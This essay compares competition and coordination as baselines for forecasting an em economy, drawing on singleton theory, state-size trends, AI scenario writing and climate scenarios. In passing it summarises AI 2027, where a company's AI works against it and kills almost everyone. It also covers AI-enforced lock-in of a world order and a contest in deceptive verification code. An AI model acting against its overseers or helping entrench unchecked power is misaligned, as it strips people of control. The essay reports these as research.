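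In a later essay, *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Hanson writes that he once thought global changes of direction would require a world government, but that policies now converge without one. He doesn't expect this to last, because he thinks cultures improve by competing. He predicts that a single world culture will decay and that other cultures will replace the civilisation that depends on it. A world government might some day cover many different cultures, but it would be harder for it to stay legitimate without shared values. In the 2020 post he also thought that the forager-like attitudes behind today's consensus would probably decline in an age of em. If he is right, shared culture could delay the em economy and then disappear once ems were in charge. But the evidence for convergence today is much better than the evidence for its future collapse.

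### Inertia supports both rules and rivalry

Barnett's argument resembles a general rule that forecasters should expect less change than seems likely. Existing institutions and habits tend to last longer than predicted, which is known as status-quo inertia. Regulation is one of the things that slow change, so a forecaster who overlooks it will usually expect change too soon.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to earlier inventions such as electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics, because factories first had to change their layout and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical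 techniques that were decades old. Safety concerns were a major reason, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce such caution.

But the status quo includes nearly two hundred sovereign states as well as regulators. Some of these states are military rivals, and no authority stands above them. Someone who expects existing arrangements to last should expect all of this to last. For contract lawyers, this suggests that most countries will keep regulating the profession and that no world body will stop one country from allowing unlimited copies. Inertia therefore supports assuming coordination within countries and competition between them, and the wage depends on which matters more.

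Hanson's account of where regulation came from makes competition and regulation even harder to separate. In the 2026 essay on excess regulation, Hanson argues that war favoured societies that could coordinate on a large scale, such as empires that could tax and conscript smaller communities. Later, rulers found that a shared national culture won more support for their wars, and people who felt they belonged to one nation became keener to regulate each other. On this account, national regulation is a by-product of rivalry between states, so a modeller can't treat a country's extensive regulation as a sign that it is about to stop competing with its neighbours.

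Inertia also slows the making of new rules. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedure for the US government's difficulty in making policy. A slow government keeps out technologies that need official permission, such as new medicines, but lets in those that don't, such as most software. Existing laws on killing could stop the first brain scans for ems, which would be destructive, but copying the resulting file might need nobody's permission. Inertia could therefore delay the first em for years but do very little to prevent mass copying after that.

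Barnett cited the lockdowns of 2020 as proof that governments will take unprecedented action when a threat is large enough. The lockdowns are good evidence that governments can regulate quickly, but they are also evidence against using inertia to support his view. A forecaster who expected things to stay much as they were would have missed both the pandemic and the lockdowns.

### How much regulation will slow AI

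Since 2025 two groups of forecasters have argued over how much regulation will slow AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes are costly. They see no clear sign that talk of an arms race has slowed AI regulation in either the United States or China. They think this is because a country that adopts AI carelessly suffers most of the resulting accidents itself, so it has little reason to lower its standards just because a rival has. Similarly, countries did not race to build nuclear power stations the way they raced to build nuclear weapons.

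This explanation works less well for ems. Accidents in a careless em city might stay local, but its contract lawyers could sell their work abroad and undercut lawyers everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, though military rivalry is the kind most likely to override safety rules.

The AI Futures Project (2025), which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not the most cautious. While hospitals struggled to introduce approved software for predicting sepsis, doctors began using ChatGPT on their own. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. It expects the most important early use of AI to be inside the companies that develop it, which face few rules on how they use their own models. Those companies could then use superintelligent AI to influence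 officials and cut red tape. The group also considers the military central to any arms race, and argues that governments will hesitate to restrain AI companies because armed forces depend on civilian AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. The example shows how strongly institutions can resist change when they control a service. It is less relevant to activities they don't control, such as a doctor typing a question into a chatbot.

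Later that year, members of the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will spread fairly gradually until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if someone developed and deployed such AI within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. They disagree mainly about what comes after today's systems, which is the period a model of the far future has to cover. Slow adoption now is therefore only weak evidence about that period.

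Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's reply, still gives regulation a large role. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives a 50% chance that more than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and he attributes almost all of that chance to regulation. His argument for a shorter delay is that regulation has held back Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years, and that AI can prove itself first in jobs that need no government approval.

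But Alexander expects regulation to slow the use of AI more than its development. His median estimates are four years for AI to go from being able to do most knowledge jobs to being smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields, and ten years for AI to spread through those jobs. In most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI exists before ordinary employers have finished adopting the earlier kind. Rules on who may use AI would then have done little to stop others from building a stronger version.

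Alexander also sees about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop AI from eliminating them. He thinks the chance of success would be 15% if the United States approached China today, but a frightening accident or a change of government in Washington could make a deal more likely. Each country would monitor the other's data centres, and he thinks the deal could gain 20 to 50 years. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because small groups outside the two countries' control would eventually be able to go ahead on their own.

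A delay of that length would ruin a forecast of when AI will transform the economy, which was Barnett's original complaint. It would matter much less to a forecast of how a society of ems would eventually live. If governments held back copying for 50 years and then gave up, the contract lawyers' wage would still fall to $2,501.

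## The case that the long run ends in a single world order

The opposite sequence is also possible. Ems might copy themselves freely for centuries, with contract lawyers earning $2,501 a year, until one government gained control of the world and capped copying permanently. Someone who expects this can accept most of Hanson's account of the em economy and still think coordination is the better baseline for the long run.

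The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It could even be a moral code that required its followers to favour one another, if enough people enforced it that holdouts did better by joining.

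A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, because it would have rivals. A singleton might also govern very little. Bostrom describes one that guarantees security in the background and otherwise leaves its inhabitants alone. It could cap copying but might never do so.

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question, but thinks it "more likely true than not".

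### What selection might remove

Bostrom had already given a reason to want a singleton in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines uploads who find it cheaper to buy mental services than to think for themselves. They hire one firm to do their arithmetic and another to handle language, and eventually pay for software that makes their personal decisions. These more efficient uploads gradually displace those who go on doing everything themselves. The economy might end up with a great deal of intelligence but nobody conscious in it. In a milder scenario, minds stay conscious but only constant drudgery pays, so play, humour and friendship die out.

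If selection did lead there, Bostrom sees two remedies. One is to prevent the ruthlessly efficient types from arising. But some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure, and blocking every new variant would require stopping society from changing. The other is to change which traits are rewarded, for instance by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that keep their human interests. A country that did this alone would face the selection among jurisdictions that Hanson describes, and it might drop the policy even before its rivals overtook it. A singleton has no rivals, so it could keep the policy as long as it liked.

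Assadi's case of a strong defensive advantage looks like an exception to Bostrom's claim that only a singleton would suffice. Bostrom answers that a country nobody could conquer would still hold a shrinking share of the world's resources as the efficient types took all the unowned ones. He would count that as a disaster too, because so much would go to waste. His claim therefore depends partly on how much of the future one hopes to save.

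Bostrom leaves open whether selection will remove what people value, writing that "we have no strong reason either for or against this assumption". He aims to weaken confidence that evolution leads somewhere good. He doesn't predict in this paper that a singleton will prevent a bad outcome, and he warns that one could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The argument therefore gives a reason to want a singleton under certain conditions, which is weak evidence that one will form. Bostrom gives slightly more reason to expect one in the 2005 paper, where he suggests that support could grow as the problems become obvious, and points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. But neither organization has ever had the power to overrule the strongest states.

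### Five thousand years of larger states

The main evidence for the singleton hypothesis is that political units have been getting larger. Bostrom traces the trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and regional alliances, and says that extrapolating it leads to a singleton. Other researchers have tried to estimate when that would happen.

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured areas on historical maps and calculated an "effective number" of states:

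N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

Here A is the world's land area outside Antarctica and Aᵢ is the area of each state. Four equal states give N = 4. If one state held 90% of the land, N would be about 1.2, however many others shared the rest. Taagepera estimates that N was as high as a million before the first states formed, and finds that it had fallen to 24 by 1995. The best-fitting curve falls by about 17% a century and reaches N = 1 around the year 3800, the date at which he gives a single world state even odds. Measuring by population instead of area moves the date to 4300, and a model combining the two gives about 4000. He considers a world state before 2600 highly unlikely.

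Taagepera reports earlier estimates of when a world state might form, and they vary widely. In 1973 Louis Marano extrapolated the growth of the largest empire and found that it would fill the world's land around 3500. In 1967 Raoul Naroll put the chance of a world state by 2200 at 50%. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who wrote *Political Expansion As an Expression of the Principle of Competitive Exclusion* (1978), projected that the number of states would fall to one around 2300. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt 2003) cites Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 states today. If the number kept falling at the average percentage rate since 1000 BC, it would reach one only around the year 4000, so Carneiro's date requires the decline to speed up.

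Such forecasts can fail. Naroll, for example, assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later. Taagepera warns that "extrapolation is not prediction" and gives a reason to doubt his own curve. Record-breaking empires often grew by claiming desert, steppe and tundra, but almost no unclaimed land is left, so any larger state would have to absorb other states.

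The effective number has also risen since the British Empire was at its largest, from 9 in 1925 to 24 in 1995. This rise counts less against a single world order than it seems to, because Taagepera's curve gives about 33 for 1925 and 29 for 1995. The world was far more consolidated than the trend in 1925 and had moved back towards it by 1995.

Assadi describes the same trend in human history and in the evolution of life, but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world and no organism has included all of life, at least since life began. The number of states could fall for thousands of years and still level off at, say, three. There is some reason to expect the fall to stop before only one is left, because states have often merged or submitted to a stronger neighbour out of fear of an enemy, and the last two states would have no third one to fear.

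The title of Carneiro's chapter refers to competitive exclusion, the ecological principle that two species living on exactly the same resources can't coexist indefinitely. If states have grown because the stronger ones absorbed the weaker, the trend towards a world state is itself a result of competition, which complicates the argument for both sides. A modeller who thinks competition is powerful then has a reason to expect an eventual winner.

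### Why Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable

Alexander Wendt, a political scientist, predicts a world state based on a causal mechanism rather than an extrapolated trend. He guesses that it will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though his theory doesn't depend on the date. In his account, people and groups want others to recognise them as having rights, and they will fight for that recognition. As long as states are sovereign, each can decide to kill foreigners without answering to anyone, so nobody's recognition is secure. Meanwhile, military rivalry keeps making weapons more destructive, which makes war harder to tolerate.

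Wendt describes five stages. States begin as enemies with no rights against each other, then recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. They then settle disputes peacefully, and later promise to defend each other. Even then any state could withdraw and rearm, so they finally hand the right to use force to a common authority. An empire that skipped these stages by conquest and denied its subjects equal standing would face revolts until it recognised them or broke up.

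Wendt acknowledges that the greatest obstacle is the great powers, which gain most from sovereignty. He expects them to give it up once small states and armed groups have weapons that can seriously threaten them. But a great power in that position might prefer to disarm everyone else. In a 2005 exchange with Wendt, Vaughn Shannon objected that a theory with a fixed end point denies people's ability to choose. Wendt had argued in his original paper that people choose the path and its speed.

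The theory is also hard to falsify. Wendt treats the past consolidation of states as evidence for it, but he also counts the break-up of the colonial empires, on the grounds that peoples must gain recognition before they will agree to unite. If both mergers and break-ups support the theory, it can't be tested by counting states.

Wendt's world state would be rather loose. Its members could keep their own armies, economies and local politics, as long as decisions about organised violence bound them all. Such a state might end war and still let each member set its own rules on copying.

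### One lasting order would be enough

The weakest-link argument, that one defector can restore competition, also works in the other direction. A world order that lasts would end competition, and it has to form only once, so any number of leagues, empires and treaties can fail first.

A model with two states of the world, competition and coordination, shows what this depends on. In each year of competition there is a chance a that a world order forms, and in each year of coordination there is a chance b that it collapses. Let s be the share of time spent coordinated. Over a long period, orders must form about as often as they collapse, so (1 − s) × a = s × b, which gives

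s = a / (a + b)

Suppose that each year a period of competition has a 1/500 chance (a) of giving way to a world order, and a world order has a 1/200 chance (b) of ending. Periods of competition then last 500 years on average and world orders last 200, so the world spends about 29% of its time coordinated. If b were 1/20,000, the share would be about 98%. As b falls to zero, the share approaches 100%, however small a is.

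If a is small, coordination still takes a long time to arrive. If a were one in a million and b were zero, coordination would eventually fill almost all of time, but only after an average of a million years of competition. That wouldn't help someone modelling an em era that lasts a year or two. If ems made political life run a thousand times faster, both rates would rise by the same factor and the share of time spent in coordination would stay at 29%, with six months of competition followed by about ten weeks of order.

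World orders might also differ in how long they last. Suppose that nine in ten collapse after an average of 200 years, while one in ten is permanent. The first permanent one would form after about 6,800 years on average. In this case most attempts at world government fail, as a sceptic would expect, but the world still ends up permanently coordinated.

If a world order were no sturdier than past empires, Taagepera's data suggest that b might be about 1/190 a year. For 78 large states that had risen and fallen, the median time spent above half their maximum size was 130 years, as a constant risk at that rate would produce. That risk would also leave about 16 of the 78 standing after 300 years, and Taagepera counts 16 that lasted that long, so a constant risk fits the record well. The durations show no trend over five millennia, so large states have not become more durable even though the technology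 of government has greatly improved.

The record is harder to reconcile with *a* = 1/500. At that rate, the chance of no world order forming in 5,000 years would be about one in 22,000. Using this figure therefore requires assuming that *a* was once far lower, which is plausible, since nobody could govern the world before rulers could send orders across it quickly. Over the roughly 180 years since the telegraph, the chance of no world order forming would be about 70%.

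### How a world order might form

Assadi describes a peaceful route and a violent one. On the peaceful route, national elites gradually give up power to global bodies. Today these bodies can withhold benefits from countries but can't compel them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, denies help with civilian nuclear power to countries it finds are trying to build nuclear weapons, but it can't use force against them. The push for a single world order might also come from a movement that does not exist yet. Someone in the year 600 predicting which state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

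World conquest would probably require one country to pull far ahead. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country with 15% today to, say, 95%. But a country that started at 15% and grew as much relative to everyone else as Britain did would reach only about 75%. Even a country with 95% of the world economy might not be able to conquer rivals that have nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more influence than its economy alone would. Several countries might also speed up together, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

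Technology could make a single world order, or singleton, more or less likely. Bostrom thinks that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could help a singleton to form, and that wider use of cryptography could hinder one that relied on central control. A country with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up.

Rival states might also build machines together to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust the shared design, because a treaty that depends on such machines could fail without anyone noticing. Assadi points to a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software to check whether objects were nuclear warheads. The code had to look legitimate to expert readers while secretly approving objects that were not warheads. The winning program could approve an object containing very little nuclear material.

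### How long it might last

Many empires fell to outside powers, which a singleton does not face. Bostrom's definition also requires a singleton to be able to defeat internal threats. A world government that a coup could topple would not qualify, so some of the singleton's stability comes from the definition. It is unclear whether any real institution could meet this definition for long.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make a lasting single world order technically feasible. Writing preserves a founder's intentions poorly, because later readers meet situations the founder did not foresee. An AI system could store a whole mind that knows those intentions and can apply them to new cases. Error-correcting codes would keep the stored copy accurate for millions of years, and spare copies around the world would protect it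 from local disasters.

The institution would then need staff who stayed loyal. AI systems don't have to age or die, so no new generation would arrive with different values. But they would have to keep learning, which might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an original copy for important decisions, or having many copies with different experiences vote on them. If changing goals were still a concern, the institution could forbid certain lines of thought or halt technological progress altogether.

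Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. If it began with uncontested economic and military power, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It could then watch for dangerous weapons, rival powers and people trying to leave for uninhabited parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation.

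If they are right, b could be close to zero. But they argue only that such stability is feasible, and they assume that most of the world's powers have already agreed to set up the institution, so their argument is little help in estimating a. They also assume that engineers will learn to give AI systems lasting goals, which they can't yet do reliably. The writer Holden Karnofsky had earlier used the same idea to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed it among the weakest parts of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The later work is much more detailed, but nobody can test whether the institution it describes would last a million years.

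Bad government might not bring a singleton down. Bostrom points out that when a state stagnates today, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and its neighbours' success may inspire reform. None of this would happen under a singleton, so a decaying one might survive for a very long time. Hanson expects a single world culture to decay until other cultures replace it, but that requires other cultures to exist.

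Assadi objects that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time for which the Earth can support life. But in the two-state model, if each order lasted that long and a new one formed within 500 years of each collapse, on average, the world would still be coordinated more than 99.9% of the time. Assadi also argues that competition can change what people want, and this may matter more. Five hundred years is plenty of time for selection among ems, and whoever founded the next order might have values that the founders of the last one would have hated. Short periods of competition could therefore determine the goals of the long-lived orders that followed them.

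### Settlers beyond control

Space is the hardest place to keep b low. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a government on Earth would need over eight years to learn of a revolt there and deliver a response. In that time, a colony of ems that doubled every month could double about a hundred times, if it didn't run out of resources first.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could send out only minds that want to obey its basic laws, including a law requiring them to give the same desire to any minds they create. It could also postpone settlement until it knew how to do this reliably. This might work if the singleton already controlled every launch, but it would not constrain settlers who left before a singleton formed.

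The two-state model leaves this case out, because it assumes that a world order can always form later. Finnveden and colleagues mention the possibility that many independent groups will set off in different directions and make global coordination permanently impossible. Competition would then be the condition that lasts. If c is the yearly chance of this happening, and a is now the yearly chance that a permanent world order forms, the chance that the order comes first is

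a / (a + c)

If a is 1/500 and c is 1/1,000, the chance that a single world order forms is about 67%. If c is 1/100, the chance falls to about 17%, even though any order that formed would last forever.

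## The case for reporting results under each regime

A modeller who can't say whether a world order will form before settlers scatter can still work out what would follow in each case. On this view, the modeller runs the model under both competition and coordination, publishes both sets of results, and treats the probability of each regime as a separate question, so there is no need to pick a political baseline. Hanson and someone who expects a cap on copying could then share the same account of hardware and wages and disagree only about how likely each regime is.

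### The procedure, applied to contract lawyers

Each regime needs a definition precise enough to put into the model. The definition has to specify the practice that the rule covers, where the rule applies, how well authorities enforce it and how long it lasts. For contract lawyers, the competition regime might allow unrestricted copying everywhere, and the coordination regime might limit copies to 20,000 worldwide. Hardware prices, training costs and client spending stay the same in both runs unless the modeller has a reason to think the regime would change them.

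Neither run gives a certain answer. Under free copying, one family of copies might still keep its price up, and a cap might leak. Suppose the modeller decides that the probability of lawyers earning less than $10,000 a year is 0.9 under competition and 0.2 under coordination. If w is the probability of the competition regime, the total probability is

P = 0.9 × w + 0.2 × (1 − w)

Someone who puts w, the probability of low wages, at 0.3 gets 0.41, and someone who puts it at 0.8 gets 0.76, even though they agree about everything in the model.

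The table adds two more results, also with invented probabilities.

| Result | Under competition | Under coordination | Total if w = 0.3 | Total if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more copy costs less than $3,000 a year | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Lawyers earn less than $10,000 a year | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| A licence to run one copy is worth over $50,000 a year | 0 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

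The cost of a copy hardly depends on w, so the modeller can report it without any condition. The value of a licence matters only if there is a cap, so a modeller who had assumed free copying would never have calculated it.

The modeller should also report where a conclusion flips. Low wages become more likely than not when w passes (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.43. Two people who put w at 0.5 and 0.8 are both above that point and can stop arguing about politics, at least for this purpose. More generally, if an outcome has probability p under competition and q under coordination, and a decision changes when the total reaches t, the turning point is

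w* = (t − q) / (p − q)

A lender who would refuse loans to new copies if the chance of low wages exceeded 0.25 has a turning point of only 0.07, so they would need to be almost sure of a cap before lending.

The 0.2 also depends on a political judgement about how well the cap would be enforced. It could be an average over a tight cap, under which the probability of low wages is 0.05, and a leaky one, under which it is 0.5, with the tight cap twice as likely. If the leaky cap were twice as likely instead, the average would be 0.35. When enforcement is this uncertain, modellers should run the leaky cap separately as a third regime.

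One reason to keep w out of the model is that an economist who can calculate an em's wage may know little about treaties. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a similar division of labour for AI risk. One group would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Their precedent is a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. An insurer can do that without deciding how likely the attack is. Independence matters because people who spend years working out one future in detail may start to find it probable.

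### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi uses separate probabilities to estimate the chance of an evolutionary future. A flowchart takes the three possible safeguards in turn: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defence. Three answers of "no" lead to an evolutionary future. Multiplying the probabilities of those answers gives a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong multilateral coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

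Assadi doesn't recommend any values. With 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 as an illustration, the bound is about 0.29.

The second and third probabilities are conditional. Whatever stops states from forming a world government, such as mistrust, may also stop them from making strong agreements. Someone might put the chance of no strong coordination at 0.5 overall, but at 0.7 if there is no world government. Using 0.5 by mistake would lower the bound to 0.21.

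The product is the probability that all three safeguards are missing. To treat it as a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, Assadi must assume that such a future is inevitable without the safeguards. The result is a minimum rather than an estimate because a safeguard can exist and still fail.

The premise could be wrong if there is a fourth safeguard, or if competition happened to produce a future that people would have chosen anyway. A modeller who thought that only 80% of unprotected futures would be evolutionary would have to lower the bound to about 0.24. Assadi also multiplies the result by the probability that neither human extinction nor a takeover by uncontrolled AI happens first. If that probability is 90%, the two corrections together lower the bound to 0.21.

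Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss an evolutionary future. To get the bound below 1% with three equal probabilities, each would have to be about 0.2, which means being 80% sure that each safeguard will appear even after the earlier ones have failed. Being 99% sure of just one would also be enough. The political evidence in the case for a single world order doesn't support either kind of confidence. But a small bound wouldn't prove that an evolutionary future is unlikely, because the bound leaves out every future in which a safeguard exists but doesn't work.

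The first two factors multiply to 0.49, the probability that neither form of coordination exists. This is only a starting point for w in the case of the contract lawyers, because a world government might not cap copying, and copying could be capped without strong coordination on everything else. Setting w to 0.49 would put the chance of low wages at 0.54.

### Climate scenarios with and without policy

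Climate researchers have reported results by scenario for decades. Their recent scenarios start from five storylines about population, economic growth and politics. Modelling teams ran each storyline without climate policy, then added enough policy to limit warming to various targets. The IPCC's 2021 report gives best estimates of warming since the late nineteenth century for five emissions paths. For 2081–2100, the estimate is 4.4°C on the highest path and 1.8°C on one with strong climate policy. For 2021–2040, it is 1.5°C or 1.6°C on all five. An engineer therefore needs to consider the argument about policy when planning a sea wall for 2100, but not when planning a drain for 2035.

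The researchers have found it harder to agree on probabilities. The IPCC's scenarios of 2000 all left out new climate policies and gave no probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* the next year that users would guess the probabilities themselves. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities suited natural systems better than social ones, where the future depends on what people choose. Their warning against false precision is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide how high to build the wall.

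Users did supply their own guesses for a later path, RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches by 2100. RCP8.5 assumes no climate policy, and its emissions were near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published by then, but many studies called it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and that existing policies pointed to warming of about 3°C. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues answered that RCP8.5 had matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1% and was still useful for planning up to mid-century.

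Both sides could be right, because the paths had barely separated by 2020. A good match over fifteen years can't show which path the world will follow for the next eighty. Those who used RCP8.5 as a forecast for 2100 mistakenly treated the absence of policy as likely and the high end of the no-policy range as its middle. An em modeller would make the same two mistakes by presenting $2,501 as the future wage when it is the lowest likely wage in a regime that may not hold.

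### Two endings and a plan

AI forecasters have recently begun to describe more than one regime. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story until autumn 2027, when a committee overseeing a fictional American company learns that the company's newest AI may be working against it. In the "race" ending, the committee presses on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the AI and has the company build a safer one, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

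The group wrote the race ending first. They then wrote the other branch, which went through several versions, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Giving both endings a common past is good practice because it keeps differences in the earlier story from affecting the comparison. It also means that the part that doesn't depend on the regime can be checked early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, which they revised to about 75% in July. Those figures are evidence about the technology, but not about which ending is more likely.

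However, the endings differ in more than the committee's decision. The slowdown ending also makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". A slowdown of a few months might end as badly as the race if alignment is hard, and the race might end without a catastrophe if alignment is easy. To separate the effect of slowing down from the effect of alignment's difficulty, the group would have needed four endings, pairing both the race and the slowdown with easy and hard alignment.

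Its next scenario, *AI 2040*, deals with stronger coordination. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who call the proposal Plan A, write that in the scenario superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2030. The AI Futures Project says on the *AI 2040* website that it doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but that it does predict what would happen if they did.

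That makes most of Plan A a conditional forecast, which people can dispute without agreeing on the chance of a deal. *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, disputes it this way at length. In the scenario, the countries in the deal limit the production of robots and AI chips. The United States is allowed 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one costs about $200,000 because of the limit, much as a cap on copying would make a licence to run one more copy of a lawyer valuable. The reviewer thinks permits would cost more. Despite the limits, US output in the scenario grows by over 80% a year from 2033, while the reviewer expects 30% to 60%.

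Some results hardly depend on the deal. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, note that only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s. If coordination on that scale postpones the loss of most jobs by only a few years, a government planning pensions or income support has reason to prepare for that loss whether it expects competition or coordination.

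Reporting results under two regimes still leaves out many others. *AI 2040* compares Plan A with four other courses the United States could take, including a nearly complete pause, but works them out in less detail. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, wants people to write competing scenarios for other proposals. Larsen (2026) argues that contradictions in a plan described only in general terms can go unnoticed until someone works through it in at least one concrete world.

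*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers a broader set of five scenarios with two endings each, and lists the assumptions behind every scenario. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor controls it or many compete. Centralised development is not the same as coordination, because a company with no serious rivals may be free of competitive pressure without any government or agreement restraining it. CFG also chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought, so the number of endings of each kind does not indicate how likely that kind is. The set is also not wholly independent of *AI 2027*, because CFG sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including that one.

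### A random check of *The Age of Em*

Hanson and Bryan Caplan tested how much the predictions in *The Age of Em* depend on one of its assumptions. Hanson said most of the predictions would hold even if Caplan's main criticisms were right, and challenged him on Twitter to check five pages chosen at random. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan used a random number generator to pick pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, then went through them passage by passage.

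Caplan changes an assumption about motivation, not regulation. Hanson's ems have human personalities and look after their own interests, but Caplan thinks their owners would select "robot-like" ems devoted to serving them. Some predictions hold under either assumption. Caplan agrees that efficient firms would quickly displace inefficient ones, and that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. Other predictions change. Caplan sees no reason for robot-like ems to form clans, Hanson's term for all the copies of one person, since they would belong to their owners' teams. And while Hanson expects humans to end up with a small fraction of all wealth, Caplan expects them to own all of it, because "Humans own ems, ems own nothing".

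Caplan had suspected that Hanson was wrong at least 90% of the time, and came away "more inclined to say Robin's only 80% wrong". He admitted that he didn't know how to score the exercise. Several of his objections had nothing to do with motivation, such as his arguments that computer viruses might trouble ems as much as germs trouble humans, and that telecommuting has not made cities much larger. The 80% therefore mixes two kinds of error, whereas a test of robustness should count only the predictions that fail because of the changed assumption. The sample was also tiny. Even if each page had received one verdict and four of five had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 99%.

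The idea is still good, and anyone could repeat it with a different regime. If a world authority limited every person to 20,000 copies, the ems on one of Caplan's pages could no longer feel secure because perhaps billions of others were just like them. On another page, productive teams spread by copying themselves whole, which they could do only until they reached the limit. The prediction that few humans can earn a wage would become doubtful in contract law, where the work would pay $125,000. But ems would still hold meetings without travelling, so they would still suffer less from traffic. On these pages, a cap threatens the predictions that depend on the number of copies, but not those that follow from ems being software.

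### Conditions that readers drop

The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 shows how easily a condition gets lost. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The text states that the prediction assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the full title omits this condition and says that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 after all.

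The same thing happened in translation. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, keeps the condition in its text, but its headline says only that such an AI may come next year. Anyone who reads just the headlines will make the mistake Barnett warned about.

The condition matters more than usual here because the forecasters don't want it to be met. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments did so and no superhuman researcher appeared, the forecast would not have been wrong, but many people would remember it as a false alarm.

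Forecasters would reduce the confusion by publishing a total probability beside the conditional one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of such an AI by the end of 2027 is 0.7 without a slowdown and 0.1 with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 0.25. The total is then 0.55, and it would drop below one half if the chance of a slowdown rose above a third. Publishing a real total would give readers a number to quote that already takes politics into account.

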